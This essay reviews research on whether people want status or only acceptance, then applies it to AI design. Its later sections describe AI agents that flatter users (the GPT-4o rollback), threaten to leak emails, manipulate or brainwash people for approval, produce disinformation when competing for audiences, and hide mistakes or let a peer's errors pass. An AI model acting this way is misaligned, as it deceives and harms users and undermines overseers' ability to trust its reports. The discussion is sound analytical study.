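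So people may want status whether or not they have it. This may be because ambitious people work harder for status and so get more of it, in which case having it need not have strengthened the desire. In *Ego, Elevation, and Exclusion*, Jordan and Mahadevan (2026) followed students over time to find out whether the status or the desire comes first. PsyPost reports that there were 528 students, and its headline summarises the result as status fuels narcissism and narcissism fuels the chase for status. If so, gaining status could strengthen the desire for it by making people more narcissistic.

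### Which rank people choose

In two 2012 studies, Anderson, Willer and others asked people what rank they would like. In a laboratory task group, 88 per cent wanted to be first or second. In groups that participants already belonged to, such as a workplace or a sports team, only 55 per cent wanted to be at or near the top.

Defenders of the belonging view could explain the gap by saying that people who already have a place in a group need rank less. But members of a real group also know who is best at what, have to keep dealing with one another afterwards, and may settle for the rank they think the group expects of them. Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, later discounted the 2012 research as evidence of what people want, because it measured the positions people felt obliged to take. Asking people to pick a rank also leaves out the possibility that they would prefer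 to have no ranks.

Yap, Galinsky and Anderson (2014) studied the question by asking participants to choose between a middling organization in which their profession had high status and a prestigious one in which it had only moderate status. A large majority preferred the middling organization. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1985 that firms rely on this preference. In his account, their most productive workers accept less than they are worth, and turn down better offers elsewhere, because they enjoy being ahead of their colleagues. But high status within a group also brings influence, so someone who wanted only to have their ideas adopted would have good reason to make the same choice.

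### Having more than others, or just having more

Economists call something a *positional good* if its value to a person depends on how much of it others have. Solnick and Hemenway (1998) looked for positional goods by asking people whether they would rather have more of something than others have, or have a larger amount of it but less than others. People cared most about their relative position for attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor, and least for holiday time. In a second study, in 2005, respondents cared more about relative position for income and home size than for health and safety.

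Anderson and colleagues see a desire for status behind this pattern, because the positional goods tend to be things others can see and admire. That seems plausible for cars and houses, but praise is more complicated. Two weeks on a beach are just as pleasant if the neighbours get three, but Felix learns very little about his own work from a supervisor who praises everyone lavishly. He might prefer to get more praise than his colleagues without wanting to be above them, because only then does he learn that the supervisor thinks well of him.

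### Two studies of superiority

Anderson and Hildreth ran a laboratory experiment and an online survey to test whether status itself is a positional good. In their terms, an individualist wants a high level of respect regardless of how much others get, while a competitive person wants more respect than others.

In the experiment, students came to the laboratory in groups of five and answered questions about their personality and their skill at recognising emotions. They read made-up summaries of the other members' scores and rated each member's status, supposedly to help choose a leader for a later exercise. The researchers then gave each student a false status rating of 4 or 6 out of 7, and told them the others had received 4 or 6 on average. Finally, the students reported their mood, life satisfaction and self-esteem, which the researchers combined into one measure of well-being.

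The 226 students in the analysis felt better when their own rating was high and when the others' ratings were low. Students who were the only ones in their group with a 6 felt better than those in groups where everyone had a 6. When everyone had the same rating, students felt almost the same whether it was a 6 or a 4. Anderson and Hildreth concluded that the students did not care at all about their absolute level of respect.

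The evidence is less decisive than this conclusion suggests. The comparison between being alone at the top and sharing it has a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. The comparison between groups of sixes and groups of fours involved only about 113 students, too few to rule out a modest difference.

Judging by the published figures, the others' ratings also mattered more to students with a 4 (roughly 0.6 standard deviations) than to students with a 6 (a little under 0.4), although this difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, people may dislike being below others more than they enjoy being above them. Someone who only dislikes being below others would be satisfied with equality.

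The leadership exercise is a more serious problem. The only student in a group with a 6 could expect to become the leader, while a student in a group of sixes had about one chance in five. Some students may therefore have been looking forward to being in charge. This would also explain why groups of sixes felt no better than groups of fours, since each student's chance of leading was the same in both.

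The survey avoided this problem by asking 715 people online to choose between two imaginary groups. In group A, their own status would be 5 and everyone else's would average 6. In group B, their own status would be one of seven values and everyone else's would average 4. Each person saw only one of the seven values.

To measure how much people care about relative status, Anderson and Hildreth borrowed a formula from economics. It assumes that satisfaction depends on x / x̄^γ, where x is a person's own status, x̄ is everyone else's average, and γ is the "degree of positionality". If γ is 0, only the person's own status matters. If it is 1, only the ratio matters. A person finds the two groups equally good when

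γ = ln(x_B / x_A) / ln(x̄_B / x̄_A)

If group B offers a status of 4.08, for example, the threshold is ln(4.08 / 5) / ln(4 / 6), or about 0.50, so anyone who chooses B should have a γ of more than 0.50.

| Own status in group B (others average 4) | γ at which A and B are equally good | Preferred B | Would be happier in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.00 | 75% | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.13 | 66% | 70% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% | 62% |
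| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% | 59% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% | 50% |
| 3.50 | 0.88 | 31% | 37% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% | 29% |

From these choices, Anderson and Hildreth estimated an average γ of 0.52 when people were asked which group they preferred and 0.56 when they were asked which would make them happier. They conclude that people care about relative status at least as much as absolute status.

The table shows that many people care how they compare with others. Two thirds would give up a quarter of a point of their own status to be above the rest instead of below them. But it is less clear that they want to be above others. In the last three rows, they would be below the average in both groups. If they mainly wanted to be above others, far fewer should have chosen B once it no longer put them there. The share choosing B fell only from 53 to 44 per cent at that point, much like the fall before it, though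 with about a hundred people per row, chance could have hidden a somewhat steeper drop.

The 27 per cent who chose B in the last row would have less respect than in group A and still be below everyone else. They may have wanted a smaller gap, or not read the question carefully. The estimate treats them as caring only about relative status, so their choices account for about half of the 0.52. People answering at random would also produce an average of 0.50, but not the steady fall from 75 to 27 per cent.

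Anderson and Hildreth found no consistent evidence that men or narcissists were more competitive about status than other people. The survey results are hard to check because their supplement gives the same figures for what people preferred and for what would make them happier, and at least one set is presumably wrong.

### Rank, or respect that depends on comparison

These results could mean that people want rank itself, or that they want respect and care about comparisons because others use them to decide whom to respect. For example, if Felix's colleagues ask for his advice because he knows more than they do, they would stop asking once they all knew as much as he does. He could then miss being consulted without wishing to be above anyone.

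This second reading is plausible because participants in the survey were told that a group tends to follow the wishes of high-status members and ignore those of low-status members. Someone with a 5 in a group where the others have a 6 might have less say than someone with a 4.5 in a group where the others have a 4, so a person who only wanted to be heard could sensibly choose the 4.5.

The laboratory experiment is harder to explain in this way. If students thought a 6 meant less when everyone got one, they should have felt they had less status in those groups. But the others' ratings made no difference to how much status the students said they had. The students may just have repeated the number they had been given. Still, this result slightly favours the view that they wanted to be ahead.

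Comparison does not have to produce a single ranking. Anderson and Hildreth imagine a scientific team that defers to its best theorist when it needs a hypothesis, its best statistician when it has results, and its best writer when it is time to publish. Each member is better than the others at something, and all have equal status overall. A person who wants respect should be happy on such a team, but one who wants rank should not. Anderson and Hildreth say such equality is extremely rare, and suggest that people's desire to be ahead may be why. But it could also be rare because one member is often better at several things the group needs.

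According to *Is Deference the Price of Being Reasonable?* (2017), group members who end up with low status care about the others' esteem as much as anyone else does. This fits a desire for respect that doesn't depend on ranking first, although some of these members may care about esteem because they still hope to rise.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

A better experiment would let everyone earn respect that means something, with nothing else depending on who gets the most:

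1. Five strangers work on a task in which each has a separate job, so that one person's success does not make another's work look worse.
2. They rate one another's work. Each participant first sees ratings that the others supposedly gave to people in earlier groups, most of them low. A high rating is then a real compliment even if everybody in the group gets one.
3. The researchers replace the real ratings with false ones, so that a participant's own rating and the others' ratings are each high or low at random. Nobody becomes a leader or wins a prize.
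4. Each participant can secretly spend part of their payment to lower the others' ratings, without changing their own.

If people want rank, they should be happiest when they alone have a high rating, and some should pay to lower the others' ratings. If they want respect, they should be just as happy when everyone has a high rating, less happy when everyone has a low one, and unwilling to pay to lower anyone's rating. Researchers could also repeat the task and let participants pay to raise their own ratings. Seeing whether those who already had high ratings stopped paying would help to show whether the desire has a limit.

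The ratings would have to be about each person's own work. Binning and Huo distinguish this kind of respect from the dignity people give one another regardless of personal qualities, and participants might be glad to share dignity but not admiration. Participants should also say how well liked they feel. In Huo and Binning's 2008 model, respect affects people partly by making them feel liked, so the pleasure of being in a group where everyone is respected might come from acceptance.

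Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Anderson and Hildreth's laboratory study comes closest. It used the same four combinations of ratings, but it tied them to leadership and did not establish what a high rating was worth. A 2002 study by Tyler and Blader suggested that people care about their own status but not about how it compares with others'. Anderson and Hildreth discount that result because the study mixed status with other things, such as performance at school.

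## Whether an artificial agent could seek acceptance without seeking rank

Psychologists have to infer what people want from what they say and do, but the designers of an artificial agent decide what earns it a reward. Suppose Nora and Felix's office gets an AI assistant whose designers reward it when people in the office like it and include it, but not for standing above anyone. It might still seek status, and each view of human motives gives a different reason why.

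### What each view predicts

If people want status only because it helps them belong, an assistant that wants acceptance should seek respect wherever respect leads to acceptance. It would try to look like an expert in a team that keeps only those who contribute, but would have no reason to among people who just want company at lunch.

If the desire for status is a separate motive, the designers have left it out. The assistant would then seek status only as a means to acceptance, so it would again act as the expert in the team but not at lunch. On the belonging view, the desire for acceptance explains all human status-seeking, so an assistant that wanted acceptance as much as people do could be just as ambitious. On the status hypothesis, the same assistant should be less ambitious than people, because it lacks their separate desire for status.

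In Byrnes's theory, the answer depends on what the designers build. If they copy Approval Reward, the drive that he thinks makes other people's good opinion rewarding, the assistant will enjoy admiration as well as affection. It will seek prestige even when prestige doesn't lead others to include it. It need not seek dominance, which Byrnes attributes mainly to a separate drive to feel feared. He would leave that drive out of an AI because he sees no use for it there.

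He has also considered making the agent treat everyone as a friend, which would remove spite. But in his theory, people react to one another's feelings by briefly simulating them, and an agent that lacks a major human emotion may do this badly. He therefore thinks designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

An agent with no drive to feel feared may still find it useful to frighten people. If its designers measure acceptance by how many meetings it attends, it could get into more of them by threatening to leak people's emails. Threats would be much less useful if the designers rewarded it for being liked.

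Designers could test whether an agent wants respect only as a means to acceptance by guaranteeing its acceptance and seeing whether it stops seeking respect. They would have to wait a while, because an agent that has learned to expect acceptance when it gains respect may keep seeking respect out of habit.

### Three agents and ten hours

An agent that wants only acceptance may still compete for it. Suppose three agents share one person, who has 10 hours a week to spend with them, and the designers measure acceptance by how many of those hours each agent gets. Whether the agents gain by outdoing one another depends on the reward:

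| What earns a reward | Hours the agents want in total | Does outdoing the others pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Each hour, up to 3 | 9 | No, because 10 hours are enough for all three |
| Each hour, up to 4 | 12 | Yes, unless the person finds 2 more hours |
| Each hour, with no limit | No fixed number | Yes, however many hours there are |
| Having more hours than either of the others | No fixed number | Yes, however many hours there are |

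With a limit of 4 hours, an equal split gives each agent 3 hours and 20 minutes. Each is 40 minutes short and can make up the difference only by taking time from another. More generally, agents gain nothing from competing when there are enough hours for all of them to reach the limit.

Only the last reward makes rank itself worth having. An agent with a limit of 4 hours would be content to come last with 4 while the others had 5 each. But someone who saw the three agents competing for the person's 10 free hours might well conclude that each wanted to come first. Giving the person two more free hours would show whether this was true, since agents that only wanted their 4 hours would then stop competing.

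The last two rewards also encourage different behaviour. Agents rewarded for getting as many hours as possible all benefit when the person has more time for them, so all three might encourage the person to cancel an evening with friends. An agent with this reward would have the same reason to do so even if it had no rivals. An agent rewarded for having the most hours gains nothing when all three get the same number of extra hours, but it can gain by cutting into another agent's time with the person, even if it gets none of that time itself.

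Leaving rank out of the reward is therefore not enough to prevent rivalry. The reward also needs a limit, and the person must have enough time for every agent to reach it. A limit of 3 hours per agent works for three agents, but if a fourth arrives, they want 12 hours in total, which is more than the person has. If the person gets busier and has only 8 hours, even three agents want too much. An agent that plans ahead may foresee such a shortage and try to become the favourite while everybody still has enough.

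The designers have made acceptance scarcer than it needs to be by measuring it in hours. Fondness is easier to share than time, although it is also harder to measure.

### What approval teaches an agent

Designers can count the hours a person spends with an assistant, but they cannot easily write a rule that detects whether the person likes it. Byrnes describes a similar symbol grounding problem in the brain. The agent would probably have to learn from people's reactions, which mix liking with admiration.

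Byrnes's proposed solution for the brain also shows how a learned signal could include both acceptance and rank. According to an essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk, the brain has circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the innate reward circuits are about to do. Each starts with many inputs, keeps those that improve its predictions and gradually ignores the rest. Suppose an agent built this way gets a reward whenever someone smiles at it. People smile at the agent when they enjoy its company, and also when it has just solved a problem that defeated everyone else. Signs of affection and signs of admiration both predict a smile, so the agent learns to find both rewarding.

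The essay calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details", but the problem does not depend on the theory. Any system that learns to predict approval will use whatever predicts it. To get a signal for liking alone, designers would need examples in which liking and admiration occur without each other, and would have to ask people about each separately. People can probably answer such questions, since survey participants clearly distinguished feeling accepted from feeling respected. But the survey statements closest to plain approval fitted neither the acceptance group nor the respect group, so it is hard to say how much a simple thumbs-up reflects liking and how much it reflects admiration.

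Training a model on people's choices between two answers also introduces comparison. An answer earns credit for beating another, however good both are, much as an agent in the last row of the table earns a reward for having the most hours. Designers can therefore reward relative success without intending to. A model trained this way does not necessarily want to win, since the losing answer often comes from the same model and the training only makes the winning kind of answer more likely.

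### Byrnes's doubts about a very capable agent

Byrnes is interested in Approval Reward because he thinks compassion alone would be dangerous in a powerful AI. An agent that cared only about how much pleasure people feel might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. In people, Approval Reward counters this single-mindedness by leading them to respect others' preferences and take pride in following social norms. He is unsure whether it would do the same in an agent much more capable than the people around it, and has set out the arguments as a debate with himself.

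An agent that wanted people to admire it and had the power to change their minds could brainwash them into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. Limiting the reward would partly help, since an agent that needed only moderate approval would gain nothing from extreme adoration. But it might still prefer brainwashed admirers, because they would never stop approving of it.

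Another worry is that people may behave well partly because they might get caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. An agent powerful enough to be certain that nobody would find out might feel no such restraint. Byrnes replies that people also care how they would look to someone who can't be fooled, rewarded or brainwashed, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. He also dislikes the thought of being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he mostly cares about being honest and correct, and less about what others think.

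Byrnes tentatively concludes that this kind of pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if designers set up the agent in the right way. He distinguishes two ways a person might come to take pride in something. Bob may become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends and favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine and so comes to admire people who know about it. Byrnes thinks the first way is risky for an AI. People approve of an agent when it seems honest, whether or not it is, and seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. The agent could end up with an ordinary desire for status, and lie and cheat to get approval.

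Byrnes would therefore prefer an agent that starts out disliking confusion and enjoying understanding things. It might then come to admire people who are honest and clear, and take pride in being like them. One reader doubted that this would remove the desire for status. Such an agent could investigate or disagree about countless things, and the reader suspected that people choose among them by an unconscious calculation about status. Byrnes replied that people also care about how the future goes and enjoy working things out for their own sake. If the reader is right, an agent with no interest in status would need some other reason to investigate one question rather than another.

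Byrnes also doubts that designers can avoid the problem by choosing when the approval has to come. He expects that an agent seeking people's immediate approval would flatter them, and that one seeking their eventual approval would manipulate them, since it would have time to change what they approve of. He has strong concerns about putting Approval Reward into an AI, but says he has no proof that it could not work.

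### Flattery in GPT-4o

Nobody has built an agent with Approval Reward, but companies do train language models on people's approval. The models' behaviour shows what such training can produce, but not that a model wants to be liked or admired in the way people do. Language models learn to imitate text by people who have those wants, and further training makes some kinds of answer more likely. Byrnes attributes the models' approval-seeking mainly to imitation, and his theory is about a different kind of AI, with a reward system more like the brain's.

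On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but withdrew it because it flattered users too much. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 29 April OpenAI had reversed the update for free users and was about to do so for paying users.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in a blog post about the update's withdrawal, quotes the company's admission that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

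OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's automated evaluations did not detect the flattery. OpenAI had asked human testers to judge tone and style but had not told them to look for flattery, and some felt that the model was slightly off. But in a trial, the small share of users who got the new version responded well to it, and the company released it. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, so flattery that earned a thumbs-up in training would probably earn one in the trial too.

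The case is not a controlled test of training on approval. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have caused the model to flatter people. The thumbs-up signal also weakened the influence of other reward signals, so flattery may have increased partly because those signals no longer held it back as much.

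The experiment by Godfrey and colleagues suggests that flattery is closer to seeking acceptance than to seeking status. An assistant that calls every idea brilliant raises the user's standing and does little for its own. So if one treats GPT-4o's flattery as an imitation of a human motive, it most resembles a desire to be liked, with little concern for being respected.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should reduce answers that please users at first but annoy them later. Byrnes's argument suggests that the same approach would be less safe in a much more capable agent, which might find it easier to change what satisfies users than to give them better answers.

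### Models that compete for an audience

GPT-4o's flattery came from training on approval without any obvious competition. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when models have to win an audience from a rival. They used two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained each in three settings:

1. The model read a description of a product, a political candidate's biography or a news article.
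2. It wrote two competing messages about it: sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts.
3. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each explained what they thought of the two messages and chose one.
4. El and Zou trained the model on whichever message the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

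They then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. With the second kind of training, Qwen won 57.5 per cent of the social media contests and 53 per cent of the election contests, but only 50.5 per cent of the sales contests. Llama won between 52.4 and 55.9 per cent. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

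The trained models also produced more harmful content. El and Zou used GPT-4o to check every message, and had people confirm that its judgements were accurate. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after the second kind of training.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
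| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

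Results were worse in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the changes were small. The most striking figure in the paper's summary, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, means that about 49 posts in 1,024 contained disinformation instead of about 17. The summary also pairs some figures that come from different training methods or models. It sets a 6.3 per cent gain in sales beside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from one kind of training and the rise from the other. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

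The connection between winning and deceiving is also weaker than the paper's title implies. Llama won more often on social media while producing less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more often. Perhaps any training on confident promotional writing makes a model less careful about facts. Researchers could test this by comparing a model trained on the winning messages with one trained on messages chosen at random.

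The experiment is still useful here because it did not reward models for their rank. The audience chose the message it preferred, and that was often enough to make false or inflammatory messages more common. Competing for approval can therefore have some of the bad effects that people associate with ambition, even in a system with no desire to come first. But the audience was deciding what to buy, whom to vote for and which post to engage with, not whether it liked the model, so the results concern influence more than acceptance.

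### Rank among model agents

Researchers have also given model agents ranks and observed how they treat one another. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted a classic sociology experiment in which people can revise a judgement after learning a partner's. Two agents each rated how positive a film review was, then saw each other's rank and rating and could revise their own rating. Barkett counted an agent as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's, and ran about 500 trials for each combination of models and rank labels.

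When both agents were copies of the same small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and had equal positions, one deferred in 42.5 per cent of trials and the other in 44.1 per cent. Barkett then told one agent that it was a senior expert and team leader, and the other that it was a junior trainee. The trainee deferred in 59 per cent of trials and the leader in 24 per cent.

The agents may have formed this apparent status hierarchy only because they were told to. The labels came with statements about whose judgement should take precedence. In a pilot study that described the agents' credentials without such statements, deference differed by only 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Barkett concludes that the models respond mainly to instructions about rank and much less to the social signals that people use to infer it.

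The thesis also includes a warning about status-seeking AI, but the experiment did not test for it because the agents could not gain or lose rank. To do so, researchers could let agents give up part of their reward for the title of team leader, a title that carried no extra influence. They could also let agents give up reward to lower one another's ratings, as in the similar test for people. An agent that made either trade might be imitating ambitious people in its training data, so the researchers would need to check whether it still made the trade when the wording of the task no longer suggested an office or a contest.

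Barkett also paired GPT-4.1 nano with an older and less capable model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the two held equal positions, each deferred in more than 75 per cent of trials. Barkett suggests that the weaker model deferred because it recognised the stronger one's ability, but this does not explain why the stronger model deferred almost exactly as often. The two models may have disagreed more often initially, which would have given both more occasions to change their ratings.

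### What an agent may lose without a desire for respect

Barkett's results also bear on conformity, a drawback of seeking acceptance that does not depend on rank. The two copies of GPT-4.1 nano had equal positions, and each still moved towards the other's rating in more than two fifths of trials. Changing one's mind can be sensible when a partner knows something new, but a copy of the same model usually doesn't. It also tends to make the same mistakes, so its opinion is weaker evidence than a second person's would be. This matters if a company uses one agent to check another's work, because a checker that wants the other agent to like it has a reason to let mistakes pass.

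Experiments by Braver, Godfrey and their colleagues suggest that people's desire for respect may limit their conformity and flattery to some extent. Designers who gave an artificial agent the desire to be liked but not the desire for respect might leave out one of the things that make people willing to disagree.

Suppose Felix shows the office assistant a plan with a serious flaw. An assistant that wanted his respect would have some reason to point out the flaw, since he might admire it for noticing. An assistant that only wanted him to like it would have less reason, unless it expected him to be grateful later. It might also hide its own mistakes, because people feel less friendly towards someone who has let them down. Training it to be kind or helpful in the ordinary sense might not prevent this. Byrnes points out that people rarely call it kind to keep pressing a disagreement, even an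 important one, after the other person wants to drop it.

If the reward for acceptance were limited, an assistant that had already reached the limit would lose little by telling Felix about the flaw, even if he was annoyed for an afternoon. But the limit would not give it a reason to speak up. For that, its designers would also have to reward it for being right, and judge that by something other than Felix's reaction, such as whether the plan worked.
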